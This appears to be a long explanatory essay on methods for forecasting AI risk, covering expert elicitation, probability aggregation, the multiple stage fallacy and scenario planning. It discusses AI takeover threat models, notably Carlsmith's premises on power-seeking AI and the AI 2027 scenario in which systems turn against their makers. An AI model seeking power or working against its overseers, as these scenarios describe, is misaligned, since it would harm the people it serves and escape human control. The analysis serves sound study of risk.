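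The method depends on having relevant seed questions. When Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used it in 2019 to forecast how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, they could test their 22 experts on measurements of ice sheets. For AI, an organiser could ask about next year's benchmark scores or company revenues. But someone who predicts those well may know little about what happens once machines can do most jobs, and no question about human extinction has a known answer to test experts against.

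Without seed questions, the organisers can't calculate weights for the experts. They also can't tell whether an expert's confidence is justified, or whether the group's 90% ranges contain the truth close to 90% of the time. Given the scores of those 320 experts, the ranges are probably too narrow. The AI Impacts surveys have this problem too, and their larger samples don't solve it.

### The IDEA protocol

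Mark Burgman and colleagues in Melbourne combined parts of both approaches in a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The experts first research the question and answer it privately. If the answer is a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on a best guess and drawing a narrow range around it.

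The facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss why they differ in order to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Unlike in a classic Delphi study, they talk to each other directly, and nobody pushes for consensus. Afterwards the experts privately give second estimates, which the facilitator adjusts to a common confidence level and combines. For example, if an expert's best guess is 10 and the upper limit is 14 with 60% confidence, the upper limit for 90% confidence becomes $10 + 4\times\frac{90}{60}$, or 16.

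Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups. Once the outcomes were known, the combined estimates proved almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion had improved both. Some of the improvement came from participants discovering that they had read the question differently. Such a discussion might have exposed the confusion over tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys, but it would be difficult to arrange for thousands of people.

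### Combining the answers

Experts often disagree so much that the method of combining their answers can determine the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an expert panel in which a quarter of the members put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Estimates of extinction risk can differ by factors of hundreds or more.

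Suppose one expert gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 25%. The ordinary average is 12.6%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so the two experts' odds are about 0.001 and 0.333. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives:

$$\sqrt{0.001001 \times 0.3333} = 0.0183$$

Odds of 0.0183 correspond to a probability of 1.8%, about a seventh of the ordinary average.

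Averaging probabilities is easiest to justify when one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. If each is equally likely to be right, the ordinary rules of probability give the event a 12.6% chance. The average also preserves warnings, because with two experts it can never fall below half the higher estimate. But differences between small probabilities barely affect it. In Adamczewski's example, one expert says 10% and another changes from 1% to 0.1%. The average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

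The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose both experts learn something that is four times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by four. The geometric mean then gives 6.8% in either order. Ordinary averaging gives 28.8% if the experts update first and 36.5% if their forecasts are combined first. A defender of averaging can reply that the evidence should also change the experts' weights. The expert who said 25% had given the evidence a higher probability, so that expert's weight should rise from 50% to 64%, and averaging with those weights gives 36.5% in either order.

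Jaime Sevilla, who argued for the geometric mean of odds in a 2021 essay, also noted that it scored better on settled Metaculus questions. Those questions are a poor guide to cases where experts differ by a factor of 250. The rule also fails when anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, since one such answer outweighs all the others. Adamczewski could therefore apply it to the AI Impacts data only by first choosing how extreme a probability to allow, and that choice largely determined the result.

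Neither rule is right when experts have different evidence. If two people start from 50%, and each has independent evidence that justifies raising that to 80%, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four. Together, the two pieces justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but both rules give 80%.

The best choice therefore depends on why the experts disagree. If they are making noisy judgements about the same evidence, the geometric mean is reasonable. If they hold rival theories of how advanced AI would behave, and at most one theory is right, the arithmetic mean is easier to defend, although equal weights still need a justification. People who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI often seem to hold rival theories. An analyst can also report a range instead of one number, for example by using the measures called belief and plausibility.

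### Who is an expert on something that does not exist?

Cooke's volcanologists and engineers had studied real volcanoes and machines, but nobody has been able to study an AI that can do every job. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about other influences on AI progress. Forecasting full automation also requires knowledge of robotics and of how jobs work. When the survey team asked for an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common category of answer was "computer and mathematical", the respondents' own field. They may have understood the difficulties of their own work better than the difficulties of other jobs.

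Different groups of experts give different dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that the median respondent gave a 50% chance, by around 2040 to 2050, of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave 2040, and a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a much later exercise in which half the participants, many of them junior AI professionals, expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The people who signed up were unusual, but that doesn't mean they were wrong, since their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate.

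For political questions, the relevant experts may not be AI researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that foreign policy specialists surveyed about 2035 disagreed on almost everything except that governments were failing to keep up. These specialists have studied how governments respond to new technologies, but have no special knowledge of how fast AI will improve.

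People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Imagine 1,000 students, of whom 100 think AI is likely to cause a disaster. If 30% of the worried students and 1% of the others become AI safety researchers, the field has 30 worried members and nine unworried ones. More than three-quarters of its members then think disaster is likely, even before they have studied the subject. Beliefs can also keep people out of a field, since those who expect AI to achieve little or do great harm may be less likely to choose a career building it.

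In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that AI systems failing to do what people intended would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. The median of 44 replies was 30%. The median in the AI Impacts survey was much lower, at 5%, though the question was different. Safety researchers may give higher numbers because they understand the danger better, or because only people who already saw the danger joined the field.

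One could look for people who changed their minds after studying the subject, or ask researchers who entered AI for other reasons. The AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about AI's social effects are close to the second group, and their 5% median suggests that the concern isn't limited to people who sought the subject out. But they had also studied the question least, so their agreement with the other respondents is weak evidence that 5% is correct.

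### When elicitation is worth doing

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who spent decades interviewing experts for policy studies, explained when such interviews are justified in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). He thought they could be valuable, but only if they built on the best available research, and only where that research still left too little knowledge for a decision that could not wait. He warned against using them as a cheap substitute for doing the research. He also pointed out that some questions have no experts in the relevant sense, since someone can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it.

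Morgan's teams spent months developing and testing questions, then interviewed experts in person, often for several hours. They defined each quantity carefully, asked for the extremes, pressed the expert to explain how the truth could fall outside them, and only then asked for a best estimate. The AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes. AI Impacts defends the survey on the grounds that governments already act on guesses about AI, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be advising them. It recommends treating the answers as rough estimates and a reason for more dedicated analysis, which is close to Morgan's view.

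Morgan was also wary of combining the judgments of experts who disagree about how the world works. He advised analysts to work through the decision separately with each expert's view and see whether the result changes. If a precaution is worth its cost even when the risk is 0.1%, it doesn't matter which expert is right. If it is worth its cost only when the risk is above 5%, the decision depends on which expert is right, and averaging their estimates to get 12.6% would hide that.

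## Breaking a question into steps

Two experts can give an AI disaster the same low probability for different reasons. One may think that dangerous AI is a century away, while the other thinks it is close but easy to control. A forecaster can show such differences by splitting the event into steps that must all happen and estimating the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of this approach. There had been too few reactor disasters to calculate a probability from past cases, so the study identified the smaller failures that would have to combine to cause one and estimated how likely those were.

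For an event that needs three steps, A, B and C, the calculation is:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\times P(B \mid A)\times P(C \mid A, B)$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the probability of C if A and B have happened. The equation is always true, but people disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probabilities in it well.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered one kind of disaster, in which people lose control of AI systems and those systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He split this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

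| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what having power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
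| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He put the third premise no higher than 40% partly because testing might reveal most problems before release and fear of liability would make companies cautious. The fourth could be false if people respond well to smaller accidents. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and that damage on this scale is very far from the end of human control.

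He called the result of about 5% "highly-unstable". When he used low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He doesn't appear to have published new figures for each premise, so readers can't tell which ones he had reconsidered.

The steps also let other people substitute their own numbers, as several outside reviewers did. Someone who now considers the first two steps settled can set them to 100%, and multiplying Carlsmith's original figures for the other four then gives 9.9%. But this assumes that the later figures should stay the same once the earlier steps have come true, and critics think that assumption is the flaw in the method.

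### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%, and he went on to win the nomination.

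Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this case to argue that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He described three errors. The first is to judge each stage without taking into account that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose an outcome needs two steps, and each has a 90% chance if some unknown fact is favourable and a 10% chance if it is not. Someone who thinks both possibilities equally likely gives each step 50% and multiplies to get 25%. But if the first step happens, the fact is probably favourable, and the chance of the second step rises to 82%. The chance of both steps is therefore 50% times 82%, or 41%.

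Even people who know this rule may not adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes our beliefs less than experiencing one. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver may have been right to start with a low number. More likely, he was wrong to think that if Trump won four stages, he would still have only even odds at each of the next two.

The second error Yudkowsky describes is leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledged that this made his own figure a lower bound. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two.

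The third error is to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. Warnings about overconfidence can make this error worse. If six steps each have a 95% chance, all six happen 74% of the time. A forecaster who gives each step only 80%, because anything higher sounds overconfident, would get 26%. With ten steps, the same forecaster would get 11% instead of 60%.

Yudkowsky advised people never to reason this way. He criticized Jeff Kaufman, among others, for using a long list of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had looked for other routes and found them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A reader still thought he had probably adjusted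 too little, because his figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, something surprising must have happened. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely.

Carlsmith defended the method by arguing that a forecaster who skips the steps still has to judge them. Someone who says "10%" without explanation has still judged whether people will build such systems and whether they could correct a failure, but nobody can inspect those judgments, and they may contain the same errors. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

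The problem remains if forecasters leave the steps unstated, or if they list routes to disaster instead of obstacles to it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which listing routes makes the estimate too high. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 10%. A forecaster who gives each route 10%, because 1% sounds too confident, gets 65%. The number of items on the list therefore strongly affects the estimate in either direction. A sensible check is to estimate the probability of the whole event directly as well, and try to explain any difference between the two results.

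### Bates and uncertain inputs

A survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that someone invents AGI. He also asked them directly for the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. The typical direct answer was 23.2%. Multiplying the typical answers to the steps gave 18.7%, which is lower, as Yudkowsky would expect, but not by much.

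Bates mainly wanted to show what happens when the inputs are uncertain. He made 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer to each step at random and multiplying the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%. He summarised all 5,000 with the geometric mean of the odds and got 1.6%.

The results were often low because one small probability greatly lowers the product. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and no later step can raise that. Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose a coin toss had decided whether the universe would contain ten billion civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising.

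Critics replied that the two cases differ. An average number of civilisations doesn't tell us the chance that there are none, but Bates's simulations already produce probabilities, and the ordinary average of those is the overall probability. For example, if two independent steps are each equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, the four combinations give 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Three of the four are below 10%, as Bates would predict, yet the average is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%, and anyone who offered those odds on many such cases would lose money, because the event would happen a quarter of the time.

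The same problem appears in Bates's results. In about 5% of his simulations the risk was 50% or more, so those simulations alone put the overall risk at 2.5% or more, above the 1.6% figure. The ordinary average of all the simulations was about 9.7%. The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% also came from a change of averaging rule. Bates had also used the geometric mean of the odds to find the typical answer to each step, and the ordinary averages of the same answers multiply to about 9.7% without any simulation.

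Bates accepted that there was a case for the ordinary average, but said the spread of results mattered more than any single figure. If a bad electrician may have wired your house, it makes sense to find out who did the work, because a dangerous house and a safe one need different precautions, and precautions based on the average risk would suit neither. This is good advice when the spread reflects a fact that someone could discover. In his survey, the spread reflected disagreement among 42 people, and a few extreme answers had a large effect. Leaving them out, as a reader suggested, raised his headline figure to about 7%.

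Picking each step's answer from a different person also treats the steps as unrelated. In the two-step example, if one unknown fact governs both steps, the two 9% cases disappear, leaving 81% and 1%, and the average rises to 41%. Bates himself called the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for work that might change its views on AI. Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

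### When the argument itself may be wrong

Bates varied the numbers in the steps but mostly kept the steps themselves fixed. The list of steps could also be wrong, and this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation only gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then:

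$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, so the report's figure barely affects the total.

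For most arguments, the chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious errors occur even in the physical sciences. The 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

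The main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into strange matter. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the two-in-a-billion figure.

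The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions and the Earth has survived them. But people can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find that their own planet had survived even if most others had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure.

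So an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, and $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$ may be very small. This term is also the hardest to estimate. If the argument fails, we have to fall back on what we would have believed without it, which again means choosing a base rate. Ord and colleagues calculated how low the term would have to be for the risk from the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths out of 6.5 billion people, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it might be that low, but that nobody had shown that it was.

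More arguments help if they are independent. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. First, the black holes should evaporate. Second, any that didn't should keep an electric charge, and natural black holes with such a charge would have visibly destroyed stars. Third, even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have consumed stars that we can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ at an Oxford conference. No set of human arguments is reliable enough to justify a number that small as the overall risk.

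When an argument puts a risk close to zero, doubt about the argument should usually raise the estimate, because almost any alternative figure is higher. For a figure like Carlsmith's 5%, the correction is modest. If there is a 10% chance that his premises are wrong, and a 20% risk in that case, the total is 6.5%. The correction is far larger for a sceptic who lists ten obstacles to an AI catastrophe, gives AI a 25% chance of passing each, and gets a risk of about one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the list is badly wrong, and a 1% risk in that case, the total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

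### Filling the steps with data

Carlsmith had to guess all six of his numbers, but for some nearer risks, researchers have begun to fill in the steps with measurements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model estimates yearly damage by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If AI raised each quantity by 50%, the total would rise about fivefold.

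The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there. The team first estimated each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and expert review. It then asked how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI able to solve particular tasks from two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. For one model, of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts answered using the IDEA protocol. This required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other models the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

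In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The size of the increase is much less certain. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. One human expert apparently ignored the starting value and gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

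The models handle related steps better than Bates's simulation did. The experts estimated each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, and each simulation used a single expert's answers throughout, which kept that person's views together. Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, report that most current models of AI risk instead assume that their inputs are independent, usually without good reason. Checking this assumption quickly becomes laborious as inputs are added, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

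The test scores are another weakness. Neither test measures the ability to trick people, which many attacks depend on, so the experts had to infer it from unrelated hacking tasks. The experts consulted by Jackson and colleagues thought such tests were better evidence that an ability exists than of how often criminals will use it or how much harm they will do with it.

Cyberattacks happen every year, so researchers can compare a model's figures with actual losses, although sources differ widely on how large those losses are. The comparison will also get harder as AI becomes a routine part of hacking, because fewer attacks without AI will be left to measure against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the team's general procedure, is meant to cover loss of control over AI too. The outcome Carlsmith considered has no yearly losses to check a model against.

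## Scenarios

A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold. It fills in details that Carlsmith's six premises leave out, such as who would build dangerous AI systems, how governments would react and what would go wrong first.

In 2006 Lena Börjeson and colleagues sorted scenarios by the question each is meant to answer. Predictive scenarios are about what will happen, exploratory ones about what could happen, and goal-based ones about how to bring about a chosen outcome. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a predictive scenario whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy". The British Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents five exploratory scenarios for finding policies that work under a range of conditions, and warns that they "are not predictions". AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is goal-based. In it, the American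 and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group thinks should happen but does not claim will happen. One reader thought the plan assumed that political leaders would share the AI safety community's view of the situation by 2028, which is a fairer criticism than that governments are doing something else.

### From nuclear war to the oil crisis

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn at RAND could not study how wars between nuclear powers usually go, because there had been none. Instead he wrote detailed accounts of how one might start, spread and end, which he called "scenarios", a word he took from Hollywood. He wanted planners to notice decisions they might face but had not thought about, such as whether to keep fighting after losing a city.

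Royal Dutch Shell took up the idea around 1970, partly through Pierre Wack, a planner at its French subsidiary. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that the company planned six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. He and his colleagues tried using Kahn's approach to consider whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured its national companies. Two answers to each question gave four scenarios, but these led only to simplistic strategies that conflicted with one another.

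Shell's top managers could not see what to do with their first scenarios, which covered slower growth, higher taxes in oil-producing countries and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Wack's team then studied the producing countries one by one. In every scenario, Iran's reserves would soon shrink relative to its production, which would give it a reason to raise prices instead of pumping more. Wack called such a development a predetermined element, and compared it to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone can foresee a flood downstream within days. In late 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

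Shell's use of scenarios in the 1970s is the method's most famous success, but much of the evidence for it comes from Wack himself. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's planners had envisioned the crises of the 1970s "to some extent", and that their scenarios were never really about prediction. Yet the later scenarios seem to have been useful because Wack argued that much higher oil prices were almost unavoidable, which is close to a forecast. According to strategy+business, most firms that write scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them.

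### Crossing two uncertainties

Many organisations still build scenarios the way Wack first did in France. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), for example, combines advances in AI with trends in talent. Suppose a labour ministry wants to use this method to decide how to spend a retraining budget up to 2030.

The ministry first specifies the decision and the date, then lists everything that could change which choice is best. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers a starting list that includes whether AI will stay controllable, how widely people will use it and whether it will replace workers or assist them. The ministry then sets aside whatever is more or less settled. For instance, everyone who will be of working age in 2030 has already been born, so the size of the workforce is fairly predictable.

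From what remains, the ministry picks the two uncertainties that matter most to the decision, which are the speed of AI progress and the speed at which employers adopt AI. Workers' skills would be a poor choice because the ministry is trying to change them, although a company might reasonably choose them. The ministry then writes a short history for each combination of the two speeds, explaining how the country got there.

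| | Employers adopt AI slowly | Employers adopt AI quickly |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | Most office jobs survive, and existing training is good enough | Firms cut routine jobs but need people to catch the AI's mistakes |
| AI progress stays fast | Jobs look safe until a recession pushes firms to catch up | Office employment falls within a few years, and people retrained for office work lose their jobs again |

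Finally, the ministry tests each spending plan against all four futures and decides which signs would suggest that each future is arriving. Courses in using AI tools do well in the top row and badly in the bottom right, while a reserve fund that pays out when jobs disappear does tolerably in all four.

The table gives each future the same space, but some may be much more likely than others. If fast progress has a 60% chance, and quick adoption has a 70% chance with fast progress but only 20% without it, the bottom right future has a 42% chance and the top right 8%. The method also leaves out most possibilities. Seven uncertainties with two values each have 128 combinations, and the ministry has looked at four. Wack regarded scenarios like these as a first step towards understanding the situation, and thought the useful work came afterwards.

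### Why detail persuades

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since every future that contains both contains a suspension. But the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

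People sometimes object that the first group might have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* answers that this was impossible, because each group saw only one of the two statements. People might instead have been estimating how likely a suspension would be if an invasion happened. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with questions about heart attacks. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had one at any age. Those students' average for the first of these figures was 45%. Other students estimated that 59% of men over 55 had had a heart attack, so the students who averaged 45% were not simply answering that question.

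The error rate fell to 25% when students instead estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they also estimated how many were over 55. Someone reading a scenario can do something similar by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating how many contain the ending, and how many of those get there by the route described.

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. All ten come true together with a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. How much of the story comes true otherwise depends on how the steps are linked. If they are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least seven of them happen. If each step needs the one before, the story stops at the first failure, and the average number of steps that happen is:

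$$0.8 + 0.8^2 + \cdots + 0.8^{10} \approx 3.6$$

Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't make a scenario realistic either. Lifland explains why in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about *AI 2027*. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a story that always takes the most likely option will never include one, even though there is a 60% chance of at least one over 30 months. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contained too few surprises, though he notes that critics could easily have attacked any particular surprise.

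### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and gave none of them a probability. It then used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers could not tell whether the top of that range was a serious danger or a remote possibility. The argument on this side of the dispute, as IPCC (2007) summarised it, is that decision-makers who get no probabilities from experts will make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias.

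Schneider had a point, because a range given without probabilities can mislead. The highest warming requires both high emissions and a climate that reacts strongly to them. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1%. A 2001 calculation that accounted for such combinations gave a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C, assuming no policies to limit emissions.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the emissions scenarios, replied that scientists usually get probabilities from repeated measurements, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. Emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make, some of them in response to the scenarios. They feared that assigning probabilities would make guesses about society look like scientific findings. Lempert, Nakicenovic and others (2004) added that governments can make good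 decisions without waiting for experts to agree on probabilities, for instance by testing policies against many possible futures.

Later events support Schneider's warning. Many researchers and journalists treated the highest of a later set of emissions scenarios as "business as usual", although its creators had given it no probability. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this scenario had become increasingly implausible and that people should stop presenting it as the most likely outcome. That episode doesn't show that anyone could have assigned good probabilities in 2000. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) concluded that the answer depends heavily on the decision and who is making it.

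A partial solution is to give probabilities for how the climate would respond to each emissions path, without estimating how likely each path is. The AI Futures Project now does something similar when it forecasts AI progress on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows it down. Readers who want to know what will happen still have to guess what governments will do.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario about AI. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems automate coding in early 2027 and then AI research, while China steals one of its models. By the end of the year AI is far better than people at every mental task. After signs emerge that the systems are working against their makers, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain doesn't slow down, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, a delay of a few months is enough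 to make the American systems safe.

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined them later that year. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. More than 100 people commented, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that the rewrite may have made the story seem more likely than it was.

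In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the team had to choose details they considered unlikely. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AI develops. The team also tried to write an ending in which a long slowdown made safety much more certain, but could not find a version that seemed realistic. Lifland thinks they learned something useful from this about how hard such an outcome would be to reach. Their failure was weak evidence, though, because a year later the same group published *AI 2040*, in which governments agree to a long delay, and called it plausible enough to aim for.

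The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but newspapers often reported that they expected it then. The most likely year is different from the median, the date by which they gave a 50% chance. Suppose someone gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 70% chance of a later date, and the median falls in 2029. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks, was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

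By January 2026 their medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the group's original most likely year with its new medians or with the output of its timelines model. The title made this mistake more likely. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but Lifland says that moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting.

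### How AI 2027 has scored so far

Lifland and colleagues have twice compared their scenario with events. They estimate how fast each quantity has moved relative to the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. In August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. The table includes some of the predictions they checked and one that Todd checked in October.

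| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
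| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

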